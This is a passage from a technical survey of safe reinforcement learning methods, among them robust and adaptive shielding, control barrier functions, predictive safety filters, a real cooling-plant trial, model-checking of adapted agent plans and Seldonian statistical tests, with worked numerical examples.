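*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. For 100 passes without a skid, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 3.6%, and for 1,000 passes it runs from 0 to 0.37%. Together, the intervals define a *robust MDP*, a set of transition models consistent with the data. The shield must keep the agent within the limit under the worst model in the set.

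The agent starts with a *violation budget* equal to the limit. With each action, it assigns a new budget to each state it might reach next. The shield checks that the average of these new budgets, under the worst model, is no more than the current budget, and that each is large enough for the agent to stay within it. In the lift example, the robot could assign a budget of 1 to the east floor and 0 to the west, which averages 0.5. If it arrives on the west floor, it has to go round.

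This avoids the impossibility theorem because the agent commits to a plan for both floors before the lift moves. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy the shield allows meets the limit under every model in the set. They also proved that, under certain conditions on the shield's simplified model, the best allowed policy earns about as much reward as the best policy that is safe under every model. Their paper *SC2* uses similar budgets for nested probability requirements, but its method needs a known model.

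The robust guarantee holds "with high confidence", which was 95% in the experiments. This is the probability that the data produce ranges that all contain the true values, not the share of trips that are safe. If the ranges are right, every policy the agent tries meets the limit, both during and after learning. If any range is wrong, there may be no protection. With a limit of 1%, the overall chance of a violation on a given trip is therefore at most about 6%, which is the 5% chance that a range is wrong plus the 1% chance of a violation allowed when they are all right.

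It takes more data to be confident in all the ranges at once than in just one. To show that a single risk is below 1% at 95% confidence, the robot needs about 370 passes without a skid. With 1,000 unknown probabilities, each range needs a confidence of 99.995%, which raises the number of passes to about 1,055. Samples alone cannot show that a transition is impossible, so the designer has to supply either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that exists.

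Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared robust shields with shields built on plain estimates in two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields met the required safety probability in all the tests. The plain ones often missed it with small and medium samples, even when their agents earned high rewards. With few samples, the robust shields reduced the agent's reward, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the ranges were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The proof is better evidence of safety than these tests, because each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, and a policy that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 without a violation.

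The samples came from a simulator that could run any action in any state. Without a simulator, the robot would have to collect the data itself, with no shield.

### RECREG and what the designer knows

RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's method for rules with a monitor, trains a task policy to earn reward and, alongside it, a backup policy solely to avoid violations. Before each step, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes the task policy's action and then follows the backup policy for the rest of the run. If this probability is above the threshold for that step, the agent takes the backup policy's action instead. The learner also assigns the rejected action a value of zero so that the task policy stops selecting it.

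The thresholds for all the steps add up to the overall limit. With a limit of 1% and 200 steps, each step could have a threshold of 0.005%. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem says that the agent then stays within the limit, provided that the backup policy's own risk at the start is below the limit. As stated, this condition is too weak. If the limit is 10%, the first of two steps carries an unavoidable risk of 9.9%, and the second step has a threshold of 5%, the shield could allow an action with a risk of 4.9% at the second step. The total risk would then be 14.3%. The designer has to make sure that the starting risk and the thresholds add up to no more than the limit.

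RECREG has three modes for different amounts of prior knowledge:

- In the *exact* mode, the designer supplies the transition probabilities and the shield works from the first episode.
- In the *model-based* mode, the agent estimates the probabilities by counting what happens. The guarantee begins once it has tried every action in every state often enough. The required number grows with (H/ε)² · |S|, where H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, ε is the tolerated error and |S| is the number of states. For 10 steps, an error of 0.01 and 100 states, this is already 100 million.
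- In the *model-free* mode, the agent learns the risk of each action directly, without a transition model. The guarantee holds only once learning has converged.

In the last two modes, the early risk estimates may be wrong, and the backup policy meant to rescue the agent starts untrained. In tests on small environments, both modes still reached the required safety probability by the end of training in almost every case. Most of the exceptions were in environments with many states.

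Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact mode with ProbShield, an earlier method in which the agent divides a violation budget among its possible next states. The table gives the safety probability and the average return over the last 100 training episodes.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG, exact | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% / −21.4 | 99.0% / −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% / 1.00 | 97.8% / 0.93 |
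| Colour bomb | 99% | 99.7% / 26.3 | 98.5% / 19.0 |
| Mini Pac-Man | 99% | 99.7% / 0.995 | 99.3% / 0.966 |

The two figures below the required level are within the reported margins of error. RECREG's simpler rule earned more reward than ProbShield on all four tasks. In theory, ProbShield should do at least as well, since it can divide the risk budget in the best possible way, but its agent has to learn how to divide the budget as well as how to act.

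For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli use a neural network to predict what will happen next. In the submarine game Seaquest, one rule required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG earned more reward than the methods they compared it with and had a low violation rate, but its safety guarantee depends on how accurate the network's predictions are.

### ProSh and the accuracy of its cost estimates

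ProSh (probabilistic shielding via risk augmentation) also works without a transition model, but it limits expected cost instead of the probability of a violation. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) give the agent a budget for future cost and train a network, the backup critic, to estimate the lowest cost achievable after each action. If the policy's planned mix of actions would cost more than the remaining budget, the shield makes the agent take the safest action some of the time. For example, if the budget is 0.5, the planned action costs 0.8 and the safest costs 0.2, the agent takes each half the time, for an average cost of 0.5.

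The shield is only as accurate as the critic. If the critic's largest error is Δ and the discount factor for costs is γ, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to

2Δ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 can raise the expected cost by as much as 20, and the limits in the experiments were only 5 and 10. The formula therefore gives only a weak guarantee early in training, when the critic has seen hardly any data. One precaution is to start with a budget below the limit. The proof that the best shielded policy approaches the best safe one also applies only to environments without randomness.

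ProSh did much better in practice than the formula guarantees. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested it on six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three random seeds each. On the two velocity tasks it stayed within the limit throughout training, and on the two circle tasks it did so after a brief initial period. On the two goal tasks, its average cost was below the limit but varied so much between seeds that the researchers did not count ProSh as reliably safe. Constrained Policy Optimization earned more reward on the goal tasks but went over the limit. A version of Sauté RL stayed within the limit but earned almost no reward.

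### Updating the shield as the agent learns

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent starts with a rough shield and records what happens as it learns. Every 1,000 episodes, software re-estimates the probability ranges and builds a new shield.

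When there is little data, the ranges are wide and the designer has to choose which end to use. Suppose the risk of an action is somewhere between 10% and 30%, and the threshold is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. (Heck and colleagues use "optimistic" to refer to unseen choices rather than unknown probabilities.) During the first 1,000 episodes, the upper figure is above the threshold for almost every action, so a robust shield falls back on allowing the actions whose estimated risk is within one percentage point of the lowest, though those estimates are still poor.

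A robust shield can also prevent the agent from ever finding out that an action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and pick any action at random, which leaves it unprotected on those steps. When they restricted these random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

Their robust shield did not always produce the safest policy. In an aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and flew it often, which narrowed the ranges along it. The route then looked safer than others the agent had hardly tried, so the shield kept the agent on it. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes.

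How far the shield looked ahead made a large difference. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows that road for 100 steps. In the gravity task, it must collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in. The table shows the average return of the final policies and their probability of an unsafe episode, averaged over 100 training runs.

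| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 / 40.1% | 30.35 / 99.2% |
| 6 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 24.61 / 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 22.16 / 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 13.55 / 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 / 0% | 8.27 / 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 / 0% | 1.24 / 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a shield with a 75-step lookahead was no better than having no shield. In the gravity task, longer lookaheads made the agent steadily safer but less successful. A shield of the same kind that used the true probabilities gave a return of 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. The adaptive shield was about as safe with a 100-step lookahead, but its agent's return was less than half as high.

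Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. Each new shield changes which actions are available, so the agent has to relearn part of its task, and the proof that learning converges behind a fixed shield no longer applies. In a task where an ant has to get past a predator, updating every 250 episodes gave an average return of −10.74 with 9.7% of episodes unsafe, compared with 6.17 and 3.7% when updating every 1,500 episodes.

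## Correcting continuous actions with safety filters

A shield can list the actions it allows because there are only a few to choose from. A robot's speed, a gripper's force or an insulin dose can take any value in a range, so a safety filter uses an inequality to define which values are permitted. If the policy proposes a value that violates the inequality, the filter changes it to the nearest permitted value.

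### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h assigns a number to each state. States with h ≥ 0 are permitted and states with h < 0 are forbidden. At every step the filter requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

The agent may therefore use up at most a fraction α of its remaining margin in one step. If h is not negative now, it cannot be negative at the next step or any later one. To choose the action, the filter solves

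minimise ‖a − a_policy‖² subject to h(f(s, a)) ≥ (1 − α) · h(s),

where a_policy is the policy's proposal and f(s, a) is the next state according to a model.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 m from a wall, so h = distance − 1, and α is 0.2. At 3 m, h is 2 and must be at least 1.6 after the next step, so the robot may approach by at most 0.4 m. If the policy proposes moving 0.6 m towards the wall and 0.5 m along it, the filter reduces the movement towards the wall to 0.4 m and leaves the movement along it unchanged. At 2.6 m the robot may approach by only 0.32 m, and the limit keeps shrinking as it gets closer to the 1 m line, so it never crosses it.

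In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the continuous-time version of this optimisation with cars in mind. For many machines, the optimisation is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes further uses, such as keeping a walking robot's feet on a row of stepping stones.

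Finding h is the difficult part. The wall example works because the robot can choose any step length. A heavier robot moving 0.6 m per step might only be able to change its step length by up to 0.2 m from one step to the next. At 1.9 m from the wall, the condition lets it move at most 0.18 m closer, but its next step must be at least 0.4 m, so no available action satisfies the condition. A valid h must leave at least one acceptable action in every permitted state, which here means also subtracting the stopping distance.

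Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the winning region, as the icy-dock shield did, instead of relying on a guess for h. It does this on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four variables. A hand-built barrier function needs less computation, but it usually rules out some safe states.

### How a small model error defeats the filter

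Suppose the floor slopes slightly, so that the robot drifts 0.05 m towards the wall at every step, and the model leaves this out. If the policy always presses to the limit, the true margin follows

h(next) = 0.8 · h(now) − 0.05,

which settles at h = −0.25. The robot ends up 0.75 m from the wall, 0.25 m inside the forbidden zone. There the filter makes it back away by 0.05 m per step, and the drift carries it forward by the same amount. The filter has solved every optimisation correctly.

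In general, the robot settles at a depth of drift ÷ α. A smaller α slows the robot's approach, which looks more cautious, but it also slows its retreat. With α = 0.05, this robot would come to rest against the wall.

Control theorists call the general result *input-to-state safety*. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) explains that a filter can keep the system inside a set somewhat larger than the permitted one when the disturbance is bounded. In the example, that larger set begins 0.75 m from the wall.

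The usual remedy is a robustness margin c, which the filter subtracts from its own prediction:

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state).

If the model never overestimates h by more than c, the original condition holds for the real robot. The table shows the robot's distance from the wall in metres, starting at 3 m.

| Step | No drift, no margin | Drift, no margin | Drift, c = 0.05 | Drift, c = 0.10 |
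|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.44 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 1.02 | 1.27 |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

A margin that is too large wastes space and can leave the filter with no permitted action. The designer rarely knows the right size in advance. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, start with a large margin known to be safe and test smaller ones while the robot is running. Each candidate margin has a score that starts at 1. In their worked example, the score rises by 5% whenever the model's error stays within the margin and falls by 45% whenever it does not. The method certifies a margin once its score reaches 20, which takes at least 62 steps. If the true chance of exceeding the margin is 10% or more at every step, the score has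 at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the robot checks it.

With a steady drift of 0.05 m, a margin of 0.06 would pass after 62 steps and a margin of 0.04 never would. But a certificate covers only what has already happened, and the floor may get steeper, so Trakas and colleagues need a bound on how much the risk can rise after certification. Even with that bound, they limit the chance of breaking the barrier condition at each step, not over a whole run.

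Timing can cause errors too. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) notes that a filter which checks its constraints only at fixed instants can miss violations between them. The paper also deals with motors that respond late, so a command affects the barrier function h only several steps after the filter approves it.

### Filters that plan a way to stop

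A *predictive safety filter* does not need a barrier function for the whole state space. It approves an action only if it can find a plan that begins with that action and ends somewhere safe. At each step it solves

minimise ‖a₀ − a_policy‖² subject to: the model's predicted states and actions are permitted for T steps, and the last state is in a terminal safe set.

From any state in the terminal set, a simple known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the heavy robot, this set could be the states in which it is standing still at least 1 m from the wall.

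Suppose this robot is 1.9 m from the wall and the policy would keep moving it 0.6 m per step. After one such step, even the hardest braking would carry the robot forward another 0.4 m and then 0.2 m, leaving it 0.7 m from the wall. The filter therefore reduces the step to 0.5 m, so that the robot can then brake with steps of 0.3 m and 0.1 m and stop exactly 1 m from the wall. The robot carries out only the 0.5 m step, then plans again. If the model is right, a plan always exists at the next step, because the rest of the old plan still works.

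With the unmodelled drift, this argument fails after one step. The robot is at 1.35 m instead of 1.4 m, and even its hardest braking would leave it at 0.95 m or closer, so the filter has no valid plan. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) falls back on the plan stored from the previous step, and *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) plans again with a shorter horizon until the system reaches the terminal set. Both responses are safe only if the designer allowed for the disturbance. One way to do this is to tighten the constraints along the plan, for example by requiring 1.05 m of clearance after one step and 1.10 m after two.

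*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a way to recover from disturbances the designer did not foresee. When no valid plan exists, a second optimisation allows some violation but penalises it. This optimisation always has a solution, and following it brings the system back towards states where the original filter works, though the robot may spend some time in the forbidden zone on the way.

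Model predictive shielding, a variant that needs less computation, checks only one fixed backup manoeuvre, much like the safe-stop test on Oh and colleagues' simulated car. If the manoeuvre would not end safely after the proposed action, the robot performs the manoeuvre immediately instead. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares filters and describes predictive ones as moving work from the design stage to the running system. The terminal set can be small and simple, but the computer must solve a planning problem at every step, and for nonlinear systems that problem is usually nonconvex and harder to solve.

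### What learning does to the guarantee

If the designer has no model, the filter can learn one. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) adds a safety layer to the end of a policy network. Before the policy starts learning, a second network learns from recorded data how each action changes a safety signal such as temperature. This network treats the effect as proportional to the action, so the layer can calculate the correction to an action with a few multiplications.

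For example, suppose a motor must stay below 70 °C. The network predicts that the next temperature will be 66 °C plus 5 °C per unit of power, and the policy proposes 1 unit. This would give 71 °C, so the layer reduces the power by (71 − 70) / 5 = 0.2 units. The researchers also tried a more flexible network that did not assume proportional effects. It corrected unsafe actions but needed a numerical search and penalty weights, and they judged it inferior.

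Like the Pac-Man supervisor, the layer checks only one step ahead, so it can let the agent reach a state from which a violation is unavoidable. Its predictions may also be wrong, especially for states unlike those in the data, and there is no bound on the error. How much of a filter's guarantee still holds depends on which part of the filter is learned from data.

| What comes from data | What the filter still guarantees |
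|---|---|
| The policy only | Compliance on every run, if the filter's model covers everything that can happen |
| The model, with a proven bound on its error | Compliance on every run, as long as the error stays within the bound |
| The model, with a statistical estimate of its uncertainty | Compliance with a stated probability, if the statistical assumptions hold |
| The safety layer, with no error bound | Nothing |

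Gaussian processes are a common choice for the third row. They predict a range of outcomes instead of a single value, and that range depends on what the designer assumes about the system's smoothness and noise. Schoellig and colleagues warn that a related method, Bayesian linear regression, is overconfident if the designer picks the wrong form of equation.

### Replace, project or mask?

Filters can correct an action by *projection*, which moves it to the nearest safe value, by *replacement*, which substitutes a random safe action or a backup controller's choice, or by *masking*, as shields do. To mask continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues scaled the whole range of actions down to the safe range. If the policy can choose between −1 and 1 but only −0.3 to 0.3 is safe, a choice of 0.5 becomes 0.15.

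They compared the three on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane. All three used the same set of safe states, and none allowed a violation on either task. The pendulum task was too easy to show a difference between them, since even the trained agents without a filter committed no violations in testing.

The table gives drone results over 30 test episodes. The first figure is the reward, where closer to zero is better. For unfiltered agents, the second figure is the violation rate. For agents with replacement or projection, it is the share of steps on which the filter changed the action. Replacement here means substituting a random safe action. TD3 and PPO are standard learning algorithms.

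| Algorithm | No filter | Replacement | Projection | Masking (reward only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 / 95% | −0.19 / 12% | −0.25 / 26% | −0.16 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 / 94% | −0.39 / 23% | −0.31 / 47% | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 / 0% | −0.13 / 2% | −0.34 / 46% | −0.25 |

A fourth algorithm, SAC, had a violation rate of 96% without a filter. Replacement changed 5% of its actions, with a reward of −0.15, and projection changed 52%, with a reward of −0.20.

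Replacement earned the most reward on average across all five algorithms tested. Projection changes each action the least, but it had to correct actions more often. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because projection puts the action on the edge of the safe range, which often leaves little room at the next step, so the next proposed action is likely to need correction too. Rounding errors at the edge also sometimes made the optimisation unsolvable, so the filter needed a fallback. Penalising corrections sometimes helped a lot. With discrete PPO, a penalty cut projection's interventions from 46% of steps to 2% and improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.24.

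They recommend replacement unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller to build on. For a machine with people nearby, a backup controller seems a better choice than a random safe action because it would be more predictable. In the drone tests with SAC, the backup controller got a slightly lower reward than random replacement (−0.21 against −0.15), but a penalty for corrections narrowed the gap (−0.17 against −0.15).

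The zero violation rates agree with the theory but are a weak test of it, because the simulator drew its gusts from the same range that the filter was built to withstand. The drone never encountered an error like the robot's unmodelled drift.

### Cooling real buildings

Cooling plants are among the best-documented settings where a learned controller has worked within fixed limits. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that a method that imitated existing controllers and then corrected the policy's actions produced far fewer temperature violations than adjusting the reward did. The review also finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

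Google's data centres are the best-known case. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that a system that had advised human operators since 2016 now controlled the cooling directly. According to Cooling Post, it reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts the energy use of different actions and picks the best one that meets its safety constraints. The local control system then checks the action again before carrying it out. ITOps Times reports that the system has eight safety mechanisms in all and that operators supervise it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public record does not rule out a more conventional predictive controller.

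*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two later trials in more detail, one at a university campus and one at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The controller set water temperatures, flow rates and the number of machines running. It had to obey 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. An action constraint might keep a chiller's target temperature between 40 and 52 °F, and a sensor constraint might keep the supply water at or below 45 °F.

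Every five minutes, the controller went through the following steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all the action constraints.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and the highest or lowest value of each constrained sensor over the next 15 minutes.
3. It discarded every combination predicted to break a sensor constraint, adding a safety margin that grew with the disagreement between the networks.
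4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. On 5% of occasions it tried another promising one.

The building's own control system could still alter the settings the learned controller chose. If the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerance, or found no acceptable action, the building's older rule-based controller took over, and an operator had to flip a switch to return control to the learned one.

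The two controllers ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. The learned one used about 9% less energy at the campus and 13% less at the complex. The networks were retrained every day, but the design guaranteed that the action constraints held. The sensor constraints held most of the time, about as often as under the older controller. The trials compared whole systems, so they cannot show how much each safeguard contributed.

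The constraints were hard to write because the building managers could recognise a bad situation but had never had to list every limit in advance. Some constraints contradicted each other and left no permitted action, and others forbade things that the older controller did routinely. Some apparent violations were therefore caused by faulty rules, and Luo and colleagues worked with the managers to relax the constraints.

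The sensors drifted as well. At times a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the 45 °F limit applied. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the supply thermometer showed 45 °F. This was correct as long as the supply thermometer was accurate. If the supply thermometer had drifted low instead, the controller would have kept its reading within the limit while the water was too warm.

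## Checking that learning has not broken a rule

A safety filter stays in place while the policy behind it changes. Without one, a designer can check each new version of the policy before the agent uses it, and reject any version that fails. The check can be a statistical test or, if the policy is simple enough, a proof.

### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon worked out the proofs for agents whose plans are small state machines. In her example, a far rover collects samples on another planet and hands them to a relay rover, which carries them to a lander. The lander also transmits data to Earth. Each agent's plan has two or three states joined by arrows, and each arrow is labelled with the combinations of actions that trigger it. For example, if the lander transmits while the relay rover is receiving samples, the lander moves from its transmitting state to its receiving state.

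The team has two rules:

- An *invariance* rule bans a combination of actions: the relay rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting. In temporal logic this is G ¬(*relay delivers* ∧ *lander transmits*).
- A *response* rule requires one event to follow another: if the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive. This is G (*far rover delivers* → F *lander receives*).

A program called a model checker combines the three plans into one joint plan, with a state for every combination of the agents' states. To check the invariance rule, it visits every state the team can reach and looks for the banned combination. To check the response rule, it looks for a loop that the team could repeat forever after the far rover's delivery without the lander ever receiving anything. The original plans pass both checks.

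The agents then adapt their plans in the field, one small change at a time. For instance, the lander may drop the action "transmit" because its transmitter has broken. After each change, the team checks the rules again. If a rule fails, the agent can undo the change and try another, or repair the plan using the sequence of actions that the model checker found to break the rule.

### Changes that need no check

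Some changes to a plan cannot break any rule. A plan satisfies a rule if every action sequence it allows satisfies that rule. Deleting an arrow can only remove sequences, so it cannot introduce a violation. Gordon proved which other changes preserve which rules.

| Change to a single plan | Invariance rules | Response rules |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an arrow, or narrow its condition | Preserved | Preserved |
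| Redirect an action along another existing arrow from the same state | Preserved | May break |
| Redirect an action so that the agent stays in the same state | Preserved | May break |
| Redirect an action along a new arrow to a different state | May break | May break |
| Add an arrow, or widen its condition to allow a new action | May break | May break |

Deleting can leave a plan that allows no sequences. Such a plan satisfies every rule, so the learner must also check that the agent still has something to do.

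Gordon's counterexample for response rules can be adapted to the delivery robot. Suppose the rule is that after picking up a parcel, the robot must eventually deliver one. In its original plan, picking up a parcel takes the robot from a "ready" state to a "loaded" state, where it makes the delivery. Learning then redirects the pick-up action so that the robot stays in "ready". The robot can now pick up parcels forever without delivering any. The same change cannot break a ban, because the robot still takes only actions it could take before.

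When several agents each change their own plans, only the first row of the table still holds. In the original plans, the lander switches to receiving at the same moment as the relay rover switches to delivering. If the lander learns to stay in its transmitting state instead, it may still be transmitting when the rover is in its delivering state, where the rover's only action is to deliver. The team can then break the invariance rule, even though each agent takes only actions that were already permitted.

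### A half-billion-fold speed-up

For changes that may break a rule, Gordon sped up the check by examining only what the change could affect. Her general method, *incremental reverification*, starts from the reachable states where the changed action is available and follows that action first. She tested it on three random plans with 45 states each, which combine into 91,125 joint states. The time to rebuild and recheck the joint plan fell from 0.4 seconds to less than 0.002 seconds for invariance rules, and from 0.77 to 0.09 seconds for response rules.

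The largest speed-up came from a more specialised test, which applies when all agents share one joint plan and learning adds an action to an existing arrow. The test does not search the plan. It rejects any new action that is a trigger, such as picking up a parcel, because that could create a duty that nothing later fulfils. If the actions already on the arrow are all responses, such as delivering a parcel, the new action must also be a response, because some sequence may depend on this arrow to fulfil its duty.

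The quick test took about 0.000006 seconds, compared with 2,871 seconds for a full check, making it nearly half a billion times faster. It never accepts a change that breaks the rule, but it often rejects harmless ones, for example when the response would have come later anyway. Half of its results on the 45-state plans were false alarms. Gordon argues that this hardly matters, because an agent can try many changes in the time one full check takes.

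The comparison also overstates the quick test's advantage, because the full check listed every violation, more than 12,000 per run on average, and started a further search for each one. In the experiment where changes caused no violations, the same full check took less than a second. Gordon's general incremental method, which also lists every violation, was only 16% faster than the full check on the slow problems, and the difference was not statistically significant.

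### Why neural networks are harder to recheck

In Gordon's plans, each change alters one or two arrows, so the checker can focus on those. One step of neural-network training changes thousands of weights, and each weight can affect the agent's choices in every state. Training also has no equivalent of the changes to Gordon's plans that are always safe, because a typical policy network gives every action at least a tiny probability and so never deletes an arrow.

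There are also too many situations to search. Gordon mentions a system with 10¹²⁰ states as one of the largest that anyone had model-checked by 2000, using techniques that exploit its regularities. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, a common input for game-playing agents, has about 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible values.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, 2025) first computes a region of weight values in which every network provably meets the specification. Training can then use any data and any algorithm, as long as each update that leaves the region is moved back into it, so updates don't need to be checked separately.

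For example, suppose a policy has a single weight w. On the icy dock, it scores "go" at 2w and "brake" at 2, and takes the action with the higher score. It brakes whenever w is below 1, so a designer could certify the range from 0 to 0.9. If further training pushes w to 1.3, the software resets it to 0.9, and the robot still brakes.

Anisimov and colleagues apply this idea to reinforcement learning in SafeAdapt. They collect examples of safe behaviour on the original task, compute a certified range for each weight, and clip every later update to those ranges. The proof covers the rule on the original task, for problems with finitely many states and actions. Giving each weight its own range can also exclude good policies. If two weights are safe whenever their sum is below 2, a designer might certify values from 0 to 0.9 for each. This rules out the pair 1.5 and 0.1, which is safe and may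 be necessary for the new task.

### Testing a candidate on fresh data

A designer who cannot prove anything about a network can still test it. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, made the test part of the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

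Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy that algorithm a produces from it, and g is positive if that policy breaks the rule. For a rule that allows violations on at most 5% of trips, g is the true violation rate minus 5%. The user chooses g and the acceptable failure probability δ but does not need to know the violation rate of any policy. The condition applies to the algorithm, which may return a rule-breaking policy with probability at most δ over all the data sets it might receive.

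A typical Seldonian algorithm has three steps:

1. It divides the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to choose a candidate, the policy that looks best among those it expects to pass the test.
3. It uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's violation rate. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the agent keeps its old policy.

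The data must be divided into one part for choosing a candidate and another for testing it, because the choice favours lucky candidates. Suppose a designer has 100 candidates that all break the rule on 6% of trips, and tries each on 100 separate trips. Any one candidate has a 6% chance of two violations or fewer, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does this well is 99.7%. An algorithm that picked the candidate with the fewest violations would choose a lucky one, which would still break the rule on about 6% of new trips.

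### How much a test can prove

The test can use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for the average of any independent measurements between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true rate ≤ observed rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of runs. Suppose the robot breaks the rule on 20 of 1,000 independent trips, an observed rate of 2%. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the added margin is √(2.996 / 2,000), or 3.9 percentage points. The upper bound is therefore about 5.9%, so the test does not certify a 5% rule. With the same observed rate, it would take about 1,665 trips to do so.

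Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound because it holds for any measurement in that range, including those that take intermediate values. If each run is recorded only as containing a violation or not, a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is tighter. For the same 20 violations it gives about 2.9%, which is easily low enough to certify the rule. A policy can therefore fail certification because the designer chose a loose bound.

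The calculation also requires running the candidate, which may be unacceptable if it could be dangerous. Thomas and colleagues' reinforcement-learning algorithm instead uses data from the old policy. The usual method is to weight each recorded run by how many times as likely the new policy is to produce it as the old one. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely to take each of ten recorded actions, the weight is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality grows with the largest possible weight, so here it would exceed 200 percentage points. Small changes to a policy are therefore much easier to certify from old data than large ones.

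Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithm on simulated insulin treatment for a person with type 1 diabetes. A policy set the dose before each meal, and the rule was that a new policy must not make dangerously low blood sugar more common than the current one did. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that broke this rule, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could find an improvement with three to six months of data. But the rule only compares the new policy with the current one, so if the current treatment is bad, the new one may be just as bad.

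### Repeated tests use up the confidence

An agent that keeps learning needs a new test for every update. Each test at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of passing a policy that breaks the rule. The chance of at least one such error across several tests is at most the sum of their separate chances (the *union bound*). For twenty tests, that sum is 20 × 5% = 100%, so there is no guarantee that all twenty results are right. If the errors are independent and each has the full 5% chance, at least one occurs 64% of the time.

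Each test therefore has to be stricter, as with the probability ranges behind a robust shield. Allowing each of the twenty tests an error probability of 0.25% keeps the overall confidence at 95%. In the example with 20 violations in 1,000 trips, this raises the Hoeffding bound from 5.9% to 7.5%. Certifying the 5% rule at an observed violation rate of 2% now takes about 3,330 trips per update, twice as many as for a single test, and nearly 67,000 trips for all twenty updates.

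If the number of updates is unknown, each test can be given a smaller error probability than the one before. Giving test number k a probability of 0.05 / (k(k + 1)) keeps the sum below 5% however many tests are run. The thousandth test would then need about 9,300 trips. That is less than six times the number needed for a single isolated test, so the main burden is collecting fresh trips for every test.

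Reusing old trips would save money but undermine the test. If a candidate fails and the algorithm adjusts it until it passes on the same data, that data has helped to choose the candidate. The candidate may then have passed by luck, as the best scorer out of 100 might.

### Restricting each update on a humanoid and a drone

RSGF-RL (robust safe gradient flow-based reinforcement learning) estimates how an update will affect compliance with the rule and corrects the update before applying it. It works much like a safety filter, but it corrects changes to the network's weights instead of actions. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Caltech researchers, describes a version for real robots.

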